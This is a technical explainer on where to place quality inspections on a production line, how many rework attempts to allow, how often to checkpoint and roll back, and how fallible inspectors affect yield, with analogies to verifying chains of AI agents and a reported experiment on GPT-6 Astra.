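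The all-or-none rule assumes that inspection costs rise in proportion to the number of units inspected, but real costs don't always do so. If inspectors have to work overtime, later inspections cost more than earlier ones, and the factory should stop when the next inspection would cost more than it saves, which might be after 40 percent of the units. Inspections that get cheaper with volume reinforce the all-or-none rule. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues found only two papers in which the running cost of inspection wasn't proportional to the number of units inspected.

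Inspection can also slow the line. *Optimal inspection effort and scheduling for a manufacturing process with repair* (1995) criticises traditional models for ignoring the extra load that inspection and repair put on a production system.

A quality limit can make partial inspection the best choice even when every cost is proportional. Suppose the factory can inspect only at the end of the 12-stage line, and its contract allows 10 percent of shipped units to be defective. Inspecting a random 87 percent of units meets the limit, and inspecting the rest would waste money if shipped defects within the limit cost the factory nothing.

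The models also assume that the factory knows the defect rates. If those rates change from lot to lot, a partial inspection can be worthwhile for what the factory learns from it, as in the earlier example of good and bad lots.

### How much the exact positions matter

The shortest route is often only slightly shorter than its rivals. In *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, a master's thesis White supervised at MIT, Trippi (1968) calculated costs for a line of 48 identical stages. At each stage, a unit has a 2 percent chance of a defect that ruins it and a 5 percent chance of one that the factory can repair for $2. Processing costs $0.20 a stage, and a defective unit that leaves the factory costs $20.

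For a batch of 1,000 units, quality-dependent costs are $19,386 with no inspection and $4,548 with inspection only at the end. The cheapest plan has four inspections, after stages 10, 21, 34 and 48, and costs $3,580. A plan with five inspections costs 29 cents more. Doubling the number of inspections to eight raises the total to $3,662, an increase of about 2 percent. With six inspections, the four roughly even arrangements that Trippi compared differ in cost by less than 0.1 percent.

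These differences are small partly because of how Trippi charges for inspection. An inspector tests only for defects that could have occurred since the previous check, at $0.025 for each type, so dividing the tests among more stations adds little to the cost. On the 12-stage line, every check costs 0.5 however recent the last one was, so unnecessary checks are more expensive. The best plan uses three checks. Six evenly spaced checks, including the final one, cost 21.8 per good unit, 6 percent more than the best plan, and twelve cost 24 percent more.

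Fixed costs make a bigger difference to the number of stations. In another of Trippi's examples, a line has ten stages and each station costs a fixed amount per batch. At $15, the cheapest plan has a station after each of the ten stages, and at $20 it has only five stations. The switch happens at about $17, so a modest change in the fixed cost can make half the stations uneconomic.

In Trippi's main example, the gaps between the four inspections grow slightly along the line, from 10 stages to 14. By the later stages the factory has removed many ruined units, so each inspection covers fewer units and costs less, which favours inspecting more often. But with fewer units left there is also less waste to prevent, which favours inspecting less often. With Trippi's figures, the second effect is stronger.

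To order the tests at a single station, Trippi uses a rule he credits to a 1962 paper by Derman. The inspector stops on finding a defect that ruins the unit, so the first test should be the one with the lowest ratio of cost to the probability of finding such a defect. If one test costs 0.5 and fails 10 percent of units, and another costs 0.2 and fails 2 percent, the more expensive test should go first. The average cost is then 0.68 per unit instead of 0.69.

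### One bad or expensive stage

Even spacing suits a line whose stages are all alike. Now suppose one stage of the 12-stage line has a yield of 0.70 instead of 0.95, or costs 10 instead of 1. The final check stays in place in both cases.

| Change to the line | Best added checks, after stages | Cost per good unit | Cost with checks left after 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 8 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
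| Stage 3 has a yield of 0.70 | 3, 7 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| Stage 10 has a yield of 0.70 | 5, 10 | 27.3 | 28.0 |
| Stage 6 costs 10 | 5, 9 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Stage 12 costs 10 | 4, 8, 11 | 30.5 | 31.7 |

A check moves to just after a stage that produces many defects, to remove them before the factory spends more on those units. If a stage is expensive, a check moves to just before it so that the factory doesn't spend the money on units that are already defective. The other check then moves to divide the rest of the line more evenly. When the last stage is the expensive one, an extra check is added before it.

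Leaving the checks after stages four and eight costs between 2 and 4 percent more than the best plan. This extra cost is larger than Trippi found for identical stages, but small compared with the extra cost of having no intermediate checks. With only the final check, the cost per good unit would be 31.4 in the two cases with a bad stage and 39.8 in the two with an expensive one.

A general rise in processing cost along the line has a much larger effect. Trippi recalculated the 48-stage line with costs that rise steadily from $0.15 at the first stage to $2.50 at the last. The best number of inspections rose from four to 18. The first came after stage five, and from stage 30 onwards there was one after every second stage.

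### Rules of thumb and how well they work

Engineers often place inspections by rules of thumb instead of solving equations. The common advice is to inspect after operations that produce many defects, and before operations that are costly, can't be undone or will hide a defect. Some also advise inspecting before a bottleneck, so that defective units don't use up its limited time.

Electronics assembly illustrates two of these rules. *A Cost-Based Allocation of Inspection Efforts in Quality Control* (Bheda and Nagarur, 2019) describes a line that prints solder paste on a bare circuit board, places the components and then melts the solder in an oven. It cites estimates that printing causes about 60 percent of solder defects. A camera inspects the paste right after printing, so the inspection follows an error-prone operation and comes before one that hides its results. Once placed, some components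 cover their own solder joints, and an inspector needs an X-ray machine to see them.

Inspection sometimes has to come before a step that conceals what needs testing. Trippi gives the example of a part that is easy to test until the factory puts the outer casing on and impossible to test afterwards. Machining is an example of a step that can be irreversible. If a machine removes too little material, an operator can often take off more, but if it removes too much, the factory may have to scrap the part, so the time to measure is before the last cut.

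Peters and Williams (1984), in *Location of Quality Inspection Stations*, tested five placement rules experimentally. Each rule was supposed to work under a particular condition, such as a certain pattern of costs or defect rates. For several of the rules, that condition had no association with how well the rule performed. Constraints in the production process also affected the results.

Suppose that stage 12 of the 12-stage line costs 5 and every other stage costs 1. The cheapest plan includes a check just before stage 12, as the rule about costly operations recommends. If stage 2 costs 5 instead, a check before it loses money, because only 5 percent of units are defective by then and the later checks will find them anyway. A check before the expensive stage pays only when enough defects have accumulated by that point.

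Each rule of thumb applies to one stage at a time, but the value of a check depends on the whole plan, so following all the rules at once would often lead to too many checks. The rules are useful for deciding which positions to try, and the factory can then compare the costs of a few plans.

### Repair, rework and branching lines

If the factory can repair defects, avoiding wasted processing is no longer a strong reason to check early. If every defect on the 12-stage line can be repaired at the same cost wherever an inspector finds it, the factory loses nothing by waiting, because it keeps the unit and all later work on it remains useful. In that case, a single check at the end is cheapest.

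An earlier check saves money only if repairs get more expensive with delay. A check after stage six costs 0.5 per unit and finds an average of 0.3 defects, so it breaks even if repairing a defect at the end costs 1.67 more than repairing it at stage six. The repair might cost that much more if workers have to remove parts added after stage six.

Rework is harder to model, because a rejected unit goes back to an earlier stage, takes up time there and may come out defective again. Yum and McDowell (1987) allowed for scrap, replacement, repair and rework, and for inspectors who mistakenly reject good units or pass defective ones. Shetwan and colleagues report that Yum and McDowell used zero-one programming, in which each possible check is a variable equal to 1 if the factory makes the check and 0 if it doesn't. Constraints describe how good and defective units flow through the line, and a computer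 looks for the cheapest combination of checks.

In *Location and sequencing of imperfect inspection operations in serial multi-stage production systems* (1991), the factory also has to choose among several inspection operations and decide their order, and errors can occur during repair.

Many products are assembled from components made on separate branches. Suppose two branches of six stages each, with the usual yields and costs, feed an assembly step that costs 1 and adds no defects. A final check follows, and the factory scraps the whole assembly if either component is bad.

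With only the final check, each good assembly costs 25.0. Checking one branch's components before assembly lowers the cost by 2.75, to 22.2. Checking the other branch's components as well lowers it by a further 3.05, to 19.2. The second check saves more because, without it, a bad component would spoil a partner that the factory has already paid to check. A planner who considered each branch separately would miss this extra saving.

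Trippi also pointed out that combining the best plans for separate branches doesn't necessarily produce the best plan for the whole. He suggested treating each finished component as a source of defects on the main line, solving each branch and the main line in turn, and repeating with the updated costs.

*Optimal Screening Plans for Nonserial Production Systems* (Britney, 1972) analyses lines with any arrangement of branches. It tracks defective material with an absorbing Markov chain, in which a unit moves between states with known probabilities until it reaches one it can't leave, such as scrapped or shipped.

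### What the models leave out

Most research still concerns simpler lines than these. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues reviewed 89 papers and found that most assumed a single serial line, although most real factories combine serial and branching sections. Few considered lines that make several products, and many assumed that inspectors never make mistakes. Most of the papers Shetwan and colleagues surveyed covered lines with only three to five workstations.

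Some researchers say the examples are small because dynamic programming becomes impractical as the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Shetwan and colleagues point out that the papers making this claim offer no evidence for it. The claim is wrong for the basic problem, where dynamic programming has to compare only n(n + 1)/2 stretches of consecutive stages for a line of n stages. Trippi's programs solved the 48-stage line in just over two minutes in 1968, but Shetwan and colleagues estimated that trying every plan for 20 stages would take 180 hours.

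Inspection placement is hard to plan when the planner has to track more than the position of the last check. In a 1968 thesis that Trippi describes, Lindsay allowed each station to test for any combination of earlier defects, so the planner has to record which defect types are still untested. With 20 types, there are more than a million possible records by the end of the line.

Real factories also have limited space, machine capacity and time. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues say that almost all authors ignore these limits. Units may have to wait for an inspector, and some stages can't stop for an inspection until the next operation is complete.

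The numbers can also be hard to obtain. Trippi doubted that most factories would know the probability of a defect at each stage unless they had kept repair records. A special study could give misleading results, because workers may behave differently when someone is watching the line. He also expected the cost of an escaped defect to be among the hardest figures to establish.

Even accurate figures go out of date as machines wear. Most of the models produce a single fixed plan, but a factory may do better to inspect less often just after maintenance and more often as its machines deteriorate. For this reason, Rezaei-Malek and colleagues developed a model in 2018 for planning inspection and preventive maintenance together.

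## Rework loops and how often to check

If the factory scraps every reject, it ships 54 good units from every 100 it starts on the 12-stage line, wherever it puts its checks. It can ship more without improving the stages by reworking the rejects. It then has to decide how many times to rework a unit, how far back to send it, and how often to check.

### Repeating a stage until it works

Suppose the factory checks a unit after every stage and repeats the stage if the unit fails. Suppose also that the check is always right and that each attempt succeeds with probability y, regardless of earlier attempts. The stage then takes one attempt with probability y, two with probability (1 − y)y, three with probability (1 − y)²y, and so on. On average, it takes 1/y attempts.

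At a yield of 0.95, a stage needs an average of 1.053 attempts per unit, or about five extra attempts for every 100 units. Each attempt costs 1.5 including its check, so the 12 stages cost 12 × 1.5/0.95, or 18.9 per good unit. With the same checks, a factory that scraps its rejects pays 25.5 per good unit. Rework leaves the rolled throughput yield at 0.540 but raises the final yield to 1.

Rework saves the most near the end of the line. At stage one, redoing a unit costs the same as starting a new one, if materials are free. At stage 12, a replacement first has to get through the 11 earlier stages, which costs 17.4. Rework there would be cheaper than replacement even if each attempt cost 15 instead of 1.5.

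A factory can't keep trying forever, and ISSSP recommends scrapping a part after a certain number of reworks. If the factory allows at most M attempts, a unit fails the stage only when all M attempts fail:

- final yield of the stage = 1 − (1 − y)ᴹ
- average attempts per unit = (1 − (1 − y)ᴹ)/y

| Attempts allowed at each stage | Final yield of one stage | Final yield over 12 stages | Cost per good unit |
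|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.540 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.970 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 19.0 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 18.9 |

One retry captures nearly all of the gain. The limit therefore costs little, provided that retries really are independent.

Unlike the factory, a chain of AI agents may keep the final attempt at a step even if the check has rejected it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this policy. With perfect checks and two attempts per step, 97 percent of 12-step chains finish correctly, the same as in the factory. The other 3 percent also run to the end, so the user pays for every step after an error that the check has already found.

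### Units that fail every time

A unit that fails a stage once is usually more likely than average to fail it again. Suppose that 90 percent of units always pass a stage and the other 10 percent pass half the time. The first-pass yield is still 0.95, but a retry succeeds for only half of the rejects instead of 95 percent of them. The average number of attempts rises from about 1.05 to 1.1, so the stage does nearly twice as much rework as the formula predicts.

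At the extreme, a unit may be stuck, meaning that it will fail a stage however often the factory repeats it. If 1 unit in 100 is stuck at each stage, the final yield over 12 stages can't exceed 0.99¹², or about 0.886, even with unlimited retries.

Suppose the first-pass yield is still 0.95. Of 100 units that reach a stage, five fail the first attempt. One of them is stuck and the other four were unlucky. The second attempt rescues most of the unlucky ones, so the units that remain are mostly stuck:

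| Attempts allowed at each stage | Share of remaining rejects rescued by the last attempt | Final yield over 12 stages | Cost per good unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 0.869 | 20.4 |
| 3 | 13% | 0.886 | 20.4 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.886 | 20.6 |
| 10 | Almost none | 0.886 | 21.8 |

Without a limit on attempts, the first stuck unit would occupy the stage forever. Two or three attempts are about right here, and the choice between them depends on how much the extra output is worth to the factory.

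A planner can't use first-pass yield alone to work out how many units are stuck, but can use rework records if they give the success rate of the first retry, the second and so on. If these rates stay level, the attempts are close to independent. If they fall towards zero, the factory is mostly retrying stuck units.

To rescue a stuck unit, someone has to change something, such as the machine, the method or the material, not just try again. Similarly, an AI agent that never received a contract's start date won't find it by retrying, though a later agent may be able to recover it from another source.

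### When rework raised yield at an LED factory

Rework can also make a unit worse. *Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning* (Schwarz, Schacht and colleagues, 2024) studies this risk at ams Osram, which makes white LEDs by coating blue ones with phosphor. A machine sprays the phosphor onto a panel of 784 chips in several layers, and the thickness of the coating determines the colour of the light. After the specified layers are on, the factory measures the colour of 36 chips, and an operator uses the average to decide whether to spray another layer.

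The factory applies the extra layer to the whole panel, so it can bring some chips to the right colour while pushing others past it. The factory can't correct a chip that has too much phosphor. It learns whether the decision was right only at the final inspection, after moulding lenses onto the chips and separating them.

The factory had records of 69,046 panels. Schwarz and colleagues left out those for which the decision was obvious, leaving 47,582. Among these, the reworked panels had a final yield 5.8 percentage points lower than the others. A manager who saw only this comparison might conclude that rework was ruining LEDs and stop reworking panels.

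But operators rework the panels that look bad, so we would expect those panels to have a lower yield. To allow for this, the researchers used double machine learning. One model predicts the yield from the measurements and the rework decision, and another predicts the operator's decision from the same measurements. Combining the two lets the researchers compare panels that were in a similar state but received different decisions. By this comparison, reworking every panel would raise the average yield by 0.9 points. Among the panels that operators chose to rework, the rework raised the average yield by 4.2 points.

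The gain differs so much between panels that choosing the right ones to rework matters more than the average effect. The rule, much like Deming's, is to rework a panel if the expected gain in yield is worth more than the extra layer costs. Schwarz and colleagues used 70 percent of the panels to estimate the gain and the rest to test several versions of the rule. Compared with no rework, the operators' own decisions had raised yield by 0.7 points according to the paper's table of results, or by 0.5 according to its text. If the extra layer were free, the new rules would have raised yield by 1.9 to 3.1 points.

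The simplest rule had the highest estimate. It used only the panel's average position along the line that the colour follows as the coating thickens. Decision trees that also used the variation between chips did no better. Operators already had nearly all the information they needed, so they could improve mainly by changing where they set the threshold.

These gains are estimates from past records, since the study didn't run the new rules on the production line. They apply only to the panels where the decision was in doubt, about two-thirds of the total. The main risk is that operators had noticed something relevant that the records don't contain. The researchers calculated how strong such a hidden influence would have to be to eliminate the gain, and found that one as strong as the panel's second colour measurement would not be enough.

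Comparing retried and untouched outputs from AI agents would raise the same problem. Hard cases fail the check more often, so retried outputs can have a lower success rate than untouched ones even if the retries help.

### Rolling back several stages at once

With a check after every stage, the 12-stage line spends about a third of its money on checking. It could check less often, but then more than one stage could be at fault when a unit is rejected. If nobody knows which stage went wrong, the factory has to redo all the work since the last check the unit passed.

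A rollback returns the work to the last checkpoint and repeats every step after it. At a checkpoint, the factory checks the work and saves it if it passes. Software can roll back easily because storing a copy of a file costs almost nothing. A factory can roll back only where it can undo the work, for example by wiping misprinted solder paste off a circuit board.

Suppose that a line of n stages has a checkpoint every k stages, each stage goes wrong with probability ε, and a check costs c. The expected cost follows in three steps:

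1. One attempt at a segment costs k for the work and c for the check.
2. The segment passes only if all k stages succeed, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. The average number of attempts is therefore 1/(1 − ε)ᵏ, by the same reasoning as for a single stage.
3. There are n/k segments, so the cost of a finished unit is:

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)⁻ᵏ

For the 12-stage line, ε is 0.05 and c is 0.5:

| Stages between checks | Chance that a segment passes | Cost if nothing fails | Cost of failed attempts | Total cost |
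|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 18.0 | 0.9 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 14.0 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 0.815 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| 6 | 0.735 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 17.7 |
| 12 | 0.540 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 23.1 |

The last row matches the cost per good unit when the factory checks once at the end and scraps the rejects, because rolling back to the beginning costs the same as starting a new unit. With checks after stages four, eight and twelve, however, rollback costs 16.6 and scrapping costs 20.6, because a failure in the last segment wastes four stages of work under rollback instead of all twelve.

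To find the best interval, Zhao and colleagues take the logarithm of T(k)/n, which is ln(1 + c/k) + βk, where β = −ln(1 − ε). The slope of this curve is zero when k² + ck = c/β, so the minimum is at:

k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c)

When errors are rare and checks aren't too expensive, this is close to √(c/ε). For the line, the exact formula gives 2.9 and the approximation 3.2, and both round to three.

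The square root comes from balancing the work of checking against the work of redoing what failed. Checking adds c/k of work per stage, and rework adds about εk. As the interval k grows, checking falls and rework rises, and their sum is lowest when they are equal. The best interval therefore changes slowly with the error rate. If the error rate fell by a factor of 100, the best interval would be only about ten times longer.

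Checking every two or four stages costs less than 2 percent more than checking every three, so the planner doesn't have to find the exact best interval. But overestimating the error rate is safer than underestimating it. Suppose the factory checks every three stages because it believes ε is 0.05. If the true rate is a quarter of that, the factory spends 4 percent more than it would with the best interval for that rate. If the true rate is four times as high, it spends 22 percent more, because three-stage segments fail about half the time.

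The formula also assumes that a check costs the same however long the segment is, which is reasonable if the checker only looks at the result. If the checker has to read every step, the cost rises with k, and longer segments no longer save anything on checking. Zhao and colleagues show that when the cost is strictly proportional to the length, the best interval is always one. On the 12-stage line, if a check cost 0.5 per stage covered, the total would be 21.0 with three-stage segments and 18.9 with one-stage segments. If the cost has a fixed part and a proportional part, the square-root rule still holds, with a somewhat smaller c.

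The expected cost can be bounded even if errors are not independent. Suppose the chance of an error at the next stage is always between 0.03 and 0.07, whatever has happened before, including earlier rollbacks. Zhao and colleagues prove that the expected cost then lies between the values of T(k) at these two rates, which are 15.3 and 17.4 for segments of three stages. A stuck unit breaks this condition because its chance of failing again after a rollback is 1. It also wastes more money than before, since each useless attempt now repeats the whole segment.

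A factory can combine checks at every stage with checks of every segment. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a chain has 1,020 steps, each with a 5 percent error rate. A quick check costs 0.2 and sometimes errs, while a perfect check costs 2. Using only perfect checks, about one every five steps, costs 1.81 per step. Using only quick checks requires two per step to keep the chance of a wrong final result below 5 percent, and costs 1.63 per step. Using one quick check at every step and a perfect check every 51 steps costs 1.41 per step, and the final result is always correct.

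### The same square root in computing and process control

Computer operators had the same problem in the 1970s, when a long job could crash hours after it started. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), observed that operators decided how often to save their work by rules of thumb with little justification. His formula for the best interval between saves is √(2Cμ), where C is the time a save takes and μ is the average running time between failures. He applied it to an IBM computer that failed about every 15 hours of running time and took 15 seconds to save, and found that it should save every 21 minutes.

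Since μ corresponds to 1/ε, Young's interval is longer than the one for rollback by a factor of √2. This is because a crash is obvious at once and destroys half an interval's work on average, while a wrong result stays hidden until the next check, so the whole segment is wasted. *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) also covers wrong results, under the name of silent errors, and gives the interval as √((V + C)μ), where V is the time a check takes. The c in the rollback formula should therefore include saving the work as well as checking it.

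When checking takes much less time than saving, it can be worth adding checks between checkpoints, since they can reveal an error before the computer wastes the rest of the interval. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues calculate that two extra checks per interval are better than none if a check takes less than a third as long as a save.

Suppose three computers run the same segment and save the result if at least two agree. A single error no longer forces a rollback, so the computers can go longer between checkpoints. The best interval then grows with the two-thirds power of μ instead of the square root. If errors were 1,000 times rarer, it would be 100 times longer, compared with about 32 times under the square-root rule.

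Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer, used similar reasoning for a machine that makes good items until something goes wrong, and bad ones until someone fixes it. Quinino, Colin and Ho (2010), in *Diagnostic errors and repetitive sequential classifications in on-line process control by attributes*, describe the procedure. The factory inspects one item in every m and stops to adjust the machine if that item is bad. Suppose an inspection costs B, each bad item costs A, and the machine goes wrong once in every u items. A fault starts, on average, halfway between two inspections, so the cost per item is about:

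B/m + mA/(2u)

This is lowest when m is √(2uB/A). The factory loses bad items instead of repeated work, but the tradeoff is the same. If it inspects at r times the best interval, the total of the two costs is (r + 1/r)/2 times the minimum. An interval twice or half the best one raises the total by 25 percent, and one ten times too long or too short makes it about five times as high.

Larger errors do occur. Haramura and Tanaka (1997) applied Taguchi's approach to a packaging line for colour film and found that the best interval between inspections was four times the existing one. If the formula described that line accurately, the old interval would have suited a machine that went wrong 16 times as often. Estimating u is the hard part, because a machine that seldom fails provides little failure data. Dasgupta and Mandal (2008), in *Estimation of Process Parameters to Determine the Optimum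 Diagnosis Interval*, warn that poor estimates can lead to the wrong interval and heavy losses.

All these formulas treat failures as scattered at random. Young doubted this from the start, writing that failures cluster "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't." Bautista-Gomez and colleagues cite a later study of nine large computer systems, all of which had periods when failures came unusually close together. One response is to use a shorter interval during those periods and a longer one the rest of the time. The survey lists the best policy for dependent failures as an open problem.

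### A test of the law on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the rollback formula on GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI. They gave it chains of 16 arithmetic steps. At each step, the model had to multiply a number by one constant, add another and keep the last 16 digits of the result. A mistake at any step made the final answer wrong.

On practice chains, the model made an error at 4.9 percent of steps. If errors are independent, it should finish 0.951¹⁶, or 45 percent, of 16-step chains correctly without checks. On 100 separate chains, it finished 51 correctly.

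The researchers then tested the cost formula at different intervals. A computer program checked each segment, and they charged for each check as if it had cost 1, 4 or 16 times as much as one step by the model. The average number of attempts per segment was close to the forecast:

| Steps between checks | Attempts per segment, forecast | Attempts per segment, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.051 | 1.049 |
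| 4 | 1.222 | 1.208 |
| 16 | 2.230 | 2.083 |

The formula also correctly predicted which of the tested intervals would cost least: 4 steps when a check cost 1, 8 when it cost 4, and 16 when it cost 16. The last result is weaker evidence than the other two because, when a check cost 16, the predicted costs of checking every 8 steps and every 16 were within 1 percent of each other, so either could easily have had the lower cost.

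In the main test, the researchers compared five kinds of policy: no checks, repeated sampling, a check at every step, rollback, and step checks combined with rollback. They wanted the policy that used the fewest tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) while failing on no more than 10 percent of chains. A yes-or-no check by the model itself used 0.874 times as many tokens as a step, so they counted each check as 0.874 steps. Based on the practice results, they chose rollback every four steps and fixed this choice before running the new chains.

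A test on 100 new chains confirmed the choice. Rollback every four steps failed once and used an average of 25.2 model calls per chain, exactly as forecast. It used the fewest calls of any policy that met the target. One pass through the chain without checks takes 16 calls, so the policy increased the number of calls by 58 percent and raised the success rate from about half to 99 percent.

The exact match in cost is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems. With an error rate of 0.049 and a check cost of 0.874, T(4) is 23.8, so the forecast of 25.2 must have included something else. The single failure also departs slightly from the theory, in which a perfect check and unlimited retries leave no errors. The choice of interval is better supported, since k* for these figures is 3.8, close to 4.

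The experiment's biggest limitation is its check. Several steps of multiplying and adding can be combined into one multiplication and one addition, so a program can calculate the correct result of a whole segment directly. The experiment left out the program's actual cost and instead counted each check at the cost of a check by the model. It therefore shows that the formula can choose a good interval when an accurate check is available at a known, fixed cost. Work such as summarising a contract has no such shortcut, so a model would have to do the checking. It would sometimes be wrong, and its checks might cost more for longer segments.

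The task also suited retries. Zhao and colleagues found that error rates varied so sharply along a chain that a single average didn't describe them well. The cost forecasts were still accurate, probably because even the harder steps usually succeeded after a few attempts. If a few steps had kept failing, the cost would have been far above the forecast.

In another experiment, the researchers linked 16 school-competition maths problems so that each answer fed into the next problem. GPT-6 Astra solved all 70 chains when it worked one problem at a time and checked each answer. It solved 65 when given a whole chain in a single call, and read less than half as much text. The difference of five chains could be due to chance. Before working out how often to check a chain of agents, a team should therefore find out whether a single call can do the whole job.

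## Inspectors that make mistakes

In the experiment with GPT-6 Astra, a program always classified segments correctly as right or wrong. Most inspectors are less reliable and can err in two ways. The miss rate, m, is the probability that an inspection accepts a defective unit (a Type II error). The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it rejects a good unit (a Type I error). A miss lets the defect continue down the line, while a false alarm causes the factory to redo or scrap good work.

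### How much bad work gets through

Suppose the factory makes 10,000 attempts at one stage of the 12-stage line. The error rate, ε, is 0.05, so 9,500 attempts are good and 500 are defective. A check with a miss rate of 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 accepts 9,025 of the good units and 100 of the defective ones. Of the 9,125 units it accepts, 1.1 percent are therefore defective. In general, the share of accepted work that is still wrong is:

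q = εm / [(1 − ε)(1 − f) + εm]

The numerator is the chance that an attempt is wrong and the check accepts it, and the denominator is the chance that the check accepts an attempt, right or wrong.

If the factory repeats each stage until the check accepts the result, a unit gets through all 12 stages correctly with probability (1 − q)¹², or 0.88, compared with 0.54 without checks and 1 with perfect checks. The check's mistakes raise the cost per unit only slightly, from 18.9 to 19.7, but they let 12 in every 100 units leave the line defective. This assumes that each check examines only the latest stage's work and that its errors are independent from one attempt to the next. For chains of AI agents, Zhao and colleagues prove an exact law that gives both the errors a fallible verifier accepts and the cost of the retries.

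The value of q depends on how often the attempts are wrong as well as on the check. The same check would leave 17 percent of accepted work wrong if half the attempts were wrong, and 65 percent if nine in ten were. A verifier that performs well on easy tasks can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, even if its miss and false-alarm rates stay the same.

The formula is easier to use when written in odds:

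q/(1 − q) = ε/(1 − ε) × m/(1 − f)

Each check a unit passes multiplies the odds that it is defective by m/(1 − f), which is 0.21 in the example. A check helps only if it accepts defective units less often than good ones (m < 1 − f). An inspector who accepts 80 percent of units at random has a miss rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

False alarms also distort the factory's records. In the example, the check rejects 400 defective units and 475 good ones, so more than half of the rejects are fine. A manager who took the rejection rate, 8.75 percent, for the defect rate would overestimate it by three-quarters. If r is the rejection rate, the true error rate is:

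ε = (r − f)/(1 − m − f)

### When another check helps

Suppose the factory adds more checks after each stage, and the checks' errors are independent. A unit moves on only if it passes every check. At the first rejection, the factory stops checking the unit and repeats the stage.

| Checks after each stage | Accepted work still wrong, per stage | Units correct after 12 stages | Good attempts wrongly rejected | Cost per finished unit |
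|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.540 | 0% | 12.0 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.876 | 5.0% | 19.7 |
| 2 | 0.23% | 0.972 | 9.8% | 27.3 |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.994 | 14.3% | 35.1 |

Each extra check costs nearly the same, about 7.7 per unit, but has fewer defects left to find. The first check pays for itself if a defective finished unit costs the factory more than 23. This threshold rises to 79 for the second check and 360 for the third. The second check also wrongly rejects between five and six good units for every defective one it catches.

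Deming's rule extends to fallible checks. Let p be the share of units that are defective when they reach the check, c the cost of the check, L the saving from catching a defective unit and R the cost of rejecting a good one. The check is worthwhile if:

p(1 − m)L > c + (1 − p)fR

If the inspector makes no mistakes, this reduces to Deming's comparison of p with k₁/k₂. Otherwise, the last term can exceed the cost of the check itself. A factory that scraps its rejects at the end of the 12-stage line loses at least 12 on each good unit it rejects, so a false-alarm rate of 0.05 costs about 0.6 per good unit, compared with 0.5 for the check.

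When false alarms are the main expense, the factory can instead use a second check to re-examine only the rejects, and repeat the stage only if that check also rejects the unit. The false-alarm rate falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, but the miss rate rises from 20 to 36 percent. This is a poor choice on the 12-stage line, where it saves 0.5 per unit but lowers the share of correct units from 0.88 to 0.80. It would suit a factory that loses an expensive unit with each false alarm and can tolerate a few more missed defects.

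The factory can also save money by checking less often but more thoroughly. Suppose it checks every three stages and rolls back to the last checkpoint after a rejection. With one check per segment, 87 percent of units are correct at a cost of 16.6. With two independent checks per segment, 97 percent are correct at a cost of 20.1, slightly more than the cost of a single check after every stage. The comparison assumes that checking three stages of work costs the same as checking one and is just as likely to find a fault.

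Longer chains need more checks at each stage to stay equally reliable, and the number of checks per stage rises with the logarithm of the number of stages. To get 99 percent of units right, a line of 12 stages needs three of these checks per stage. A line of 1,200 stages needs six, and six checks together reject about 26 percent of good attempts. Zhao and colleagues find the same growth for agents that have no check and must sample each step repeatedly and compare the answers. Their proof uses tasks in which a wrong choice produces no later sign of trouble. A perfect check at each step removes this logarithmic growth, which is a large part of its value in a long chain.

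### Checks that share their mistakes

All these gains depend on the second check catching defects that the first one missed. Let s be the probability that the second check misses a defect that the first missed. If the checks are independent, s is 0.2, and 97 percent of units are correct after 12 stages. If s is 0.6, 92 percent are correct, and if s is 1, the second check catches nothing new.

A second check can even do slight harm if it misses exactly the same defects as the first but raises its own false alarms. It then removes good units and leaves the bad ones, so the share of correct units falls from 0.876 to 0.870. If its false alarms also coincide with those of the first check, the share stays at 0.876, but the factory pays 25.7 per unit instead of 19.7.

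Baudin (2012), in *Deming’s Point 3 of 14*, points out that properly calibrated automatic test equipment gives consistent results, but that people have to program it to test for the right things. If they leave out a fault, running the test again won't find it. Similarly, an AI verifier with no access to the document that would reveal an error won't find the error, however many times someone asks it.

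Inspectors can miss the same defects even when they never communicate, because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all defects are easy, with a miss rate of 0.1, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 0.9. One inspector misses half of all defects. Two inspectors both miss 1 percent of the easy defects and 81 percent of the hard ones, or 41 percent overall. Multiplying their average miss rates, which assumes independence, would give only 25 percent.

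This range is realistic. In slides titled *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), Judi See, a human-factors researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, gives preliminary results for inspectors of small foil tabs. Their accuracy varied from about 10 percent for some types of defect to about 90 percent for others. But the slides also summarise a review of research since the 1950s, which found that no defect is detected by all inspectors and that detection varies over time. A second inspector therefore has some chance of finding what the first missed, though less than the multiplication suggests.

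Two checks are more likely to make different mistakes if they are of different kinds. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) describes work on jet-engine bearings in which neither unaided people nor a fully automatic system was effective. Another study it cites found that people, sensors and computers together usually did better than any one of them alone. In a chain of AI agents, a program that recalculates a total is likely to add more to a model's review than a second reading by the same model.

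### How accurate human inspectors are

A miss rate of 0.2 is near the good end of what people achieve. See and colleagues cite a minimum error rate of about one in 1,000 for very simple accept-or-reject tasks. Most inspections are much more complex and typically have error rates of 20 to 30 percent, with many more misses than false alarms. Detection was only around 50 percent in recent studies of liquid penetrant testing, where an inspector looks for dye that has seeped into surface cracks.

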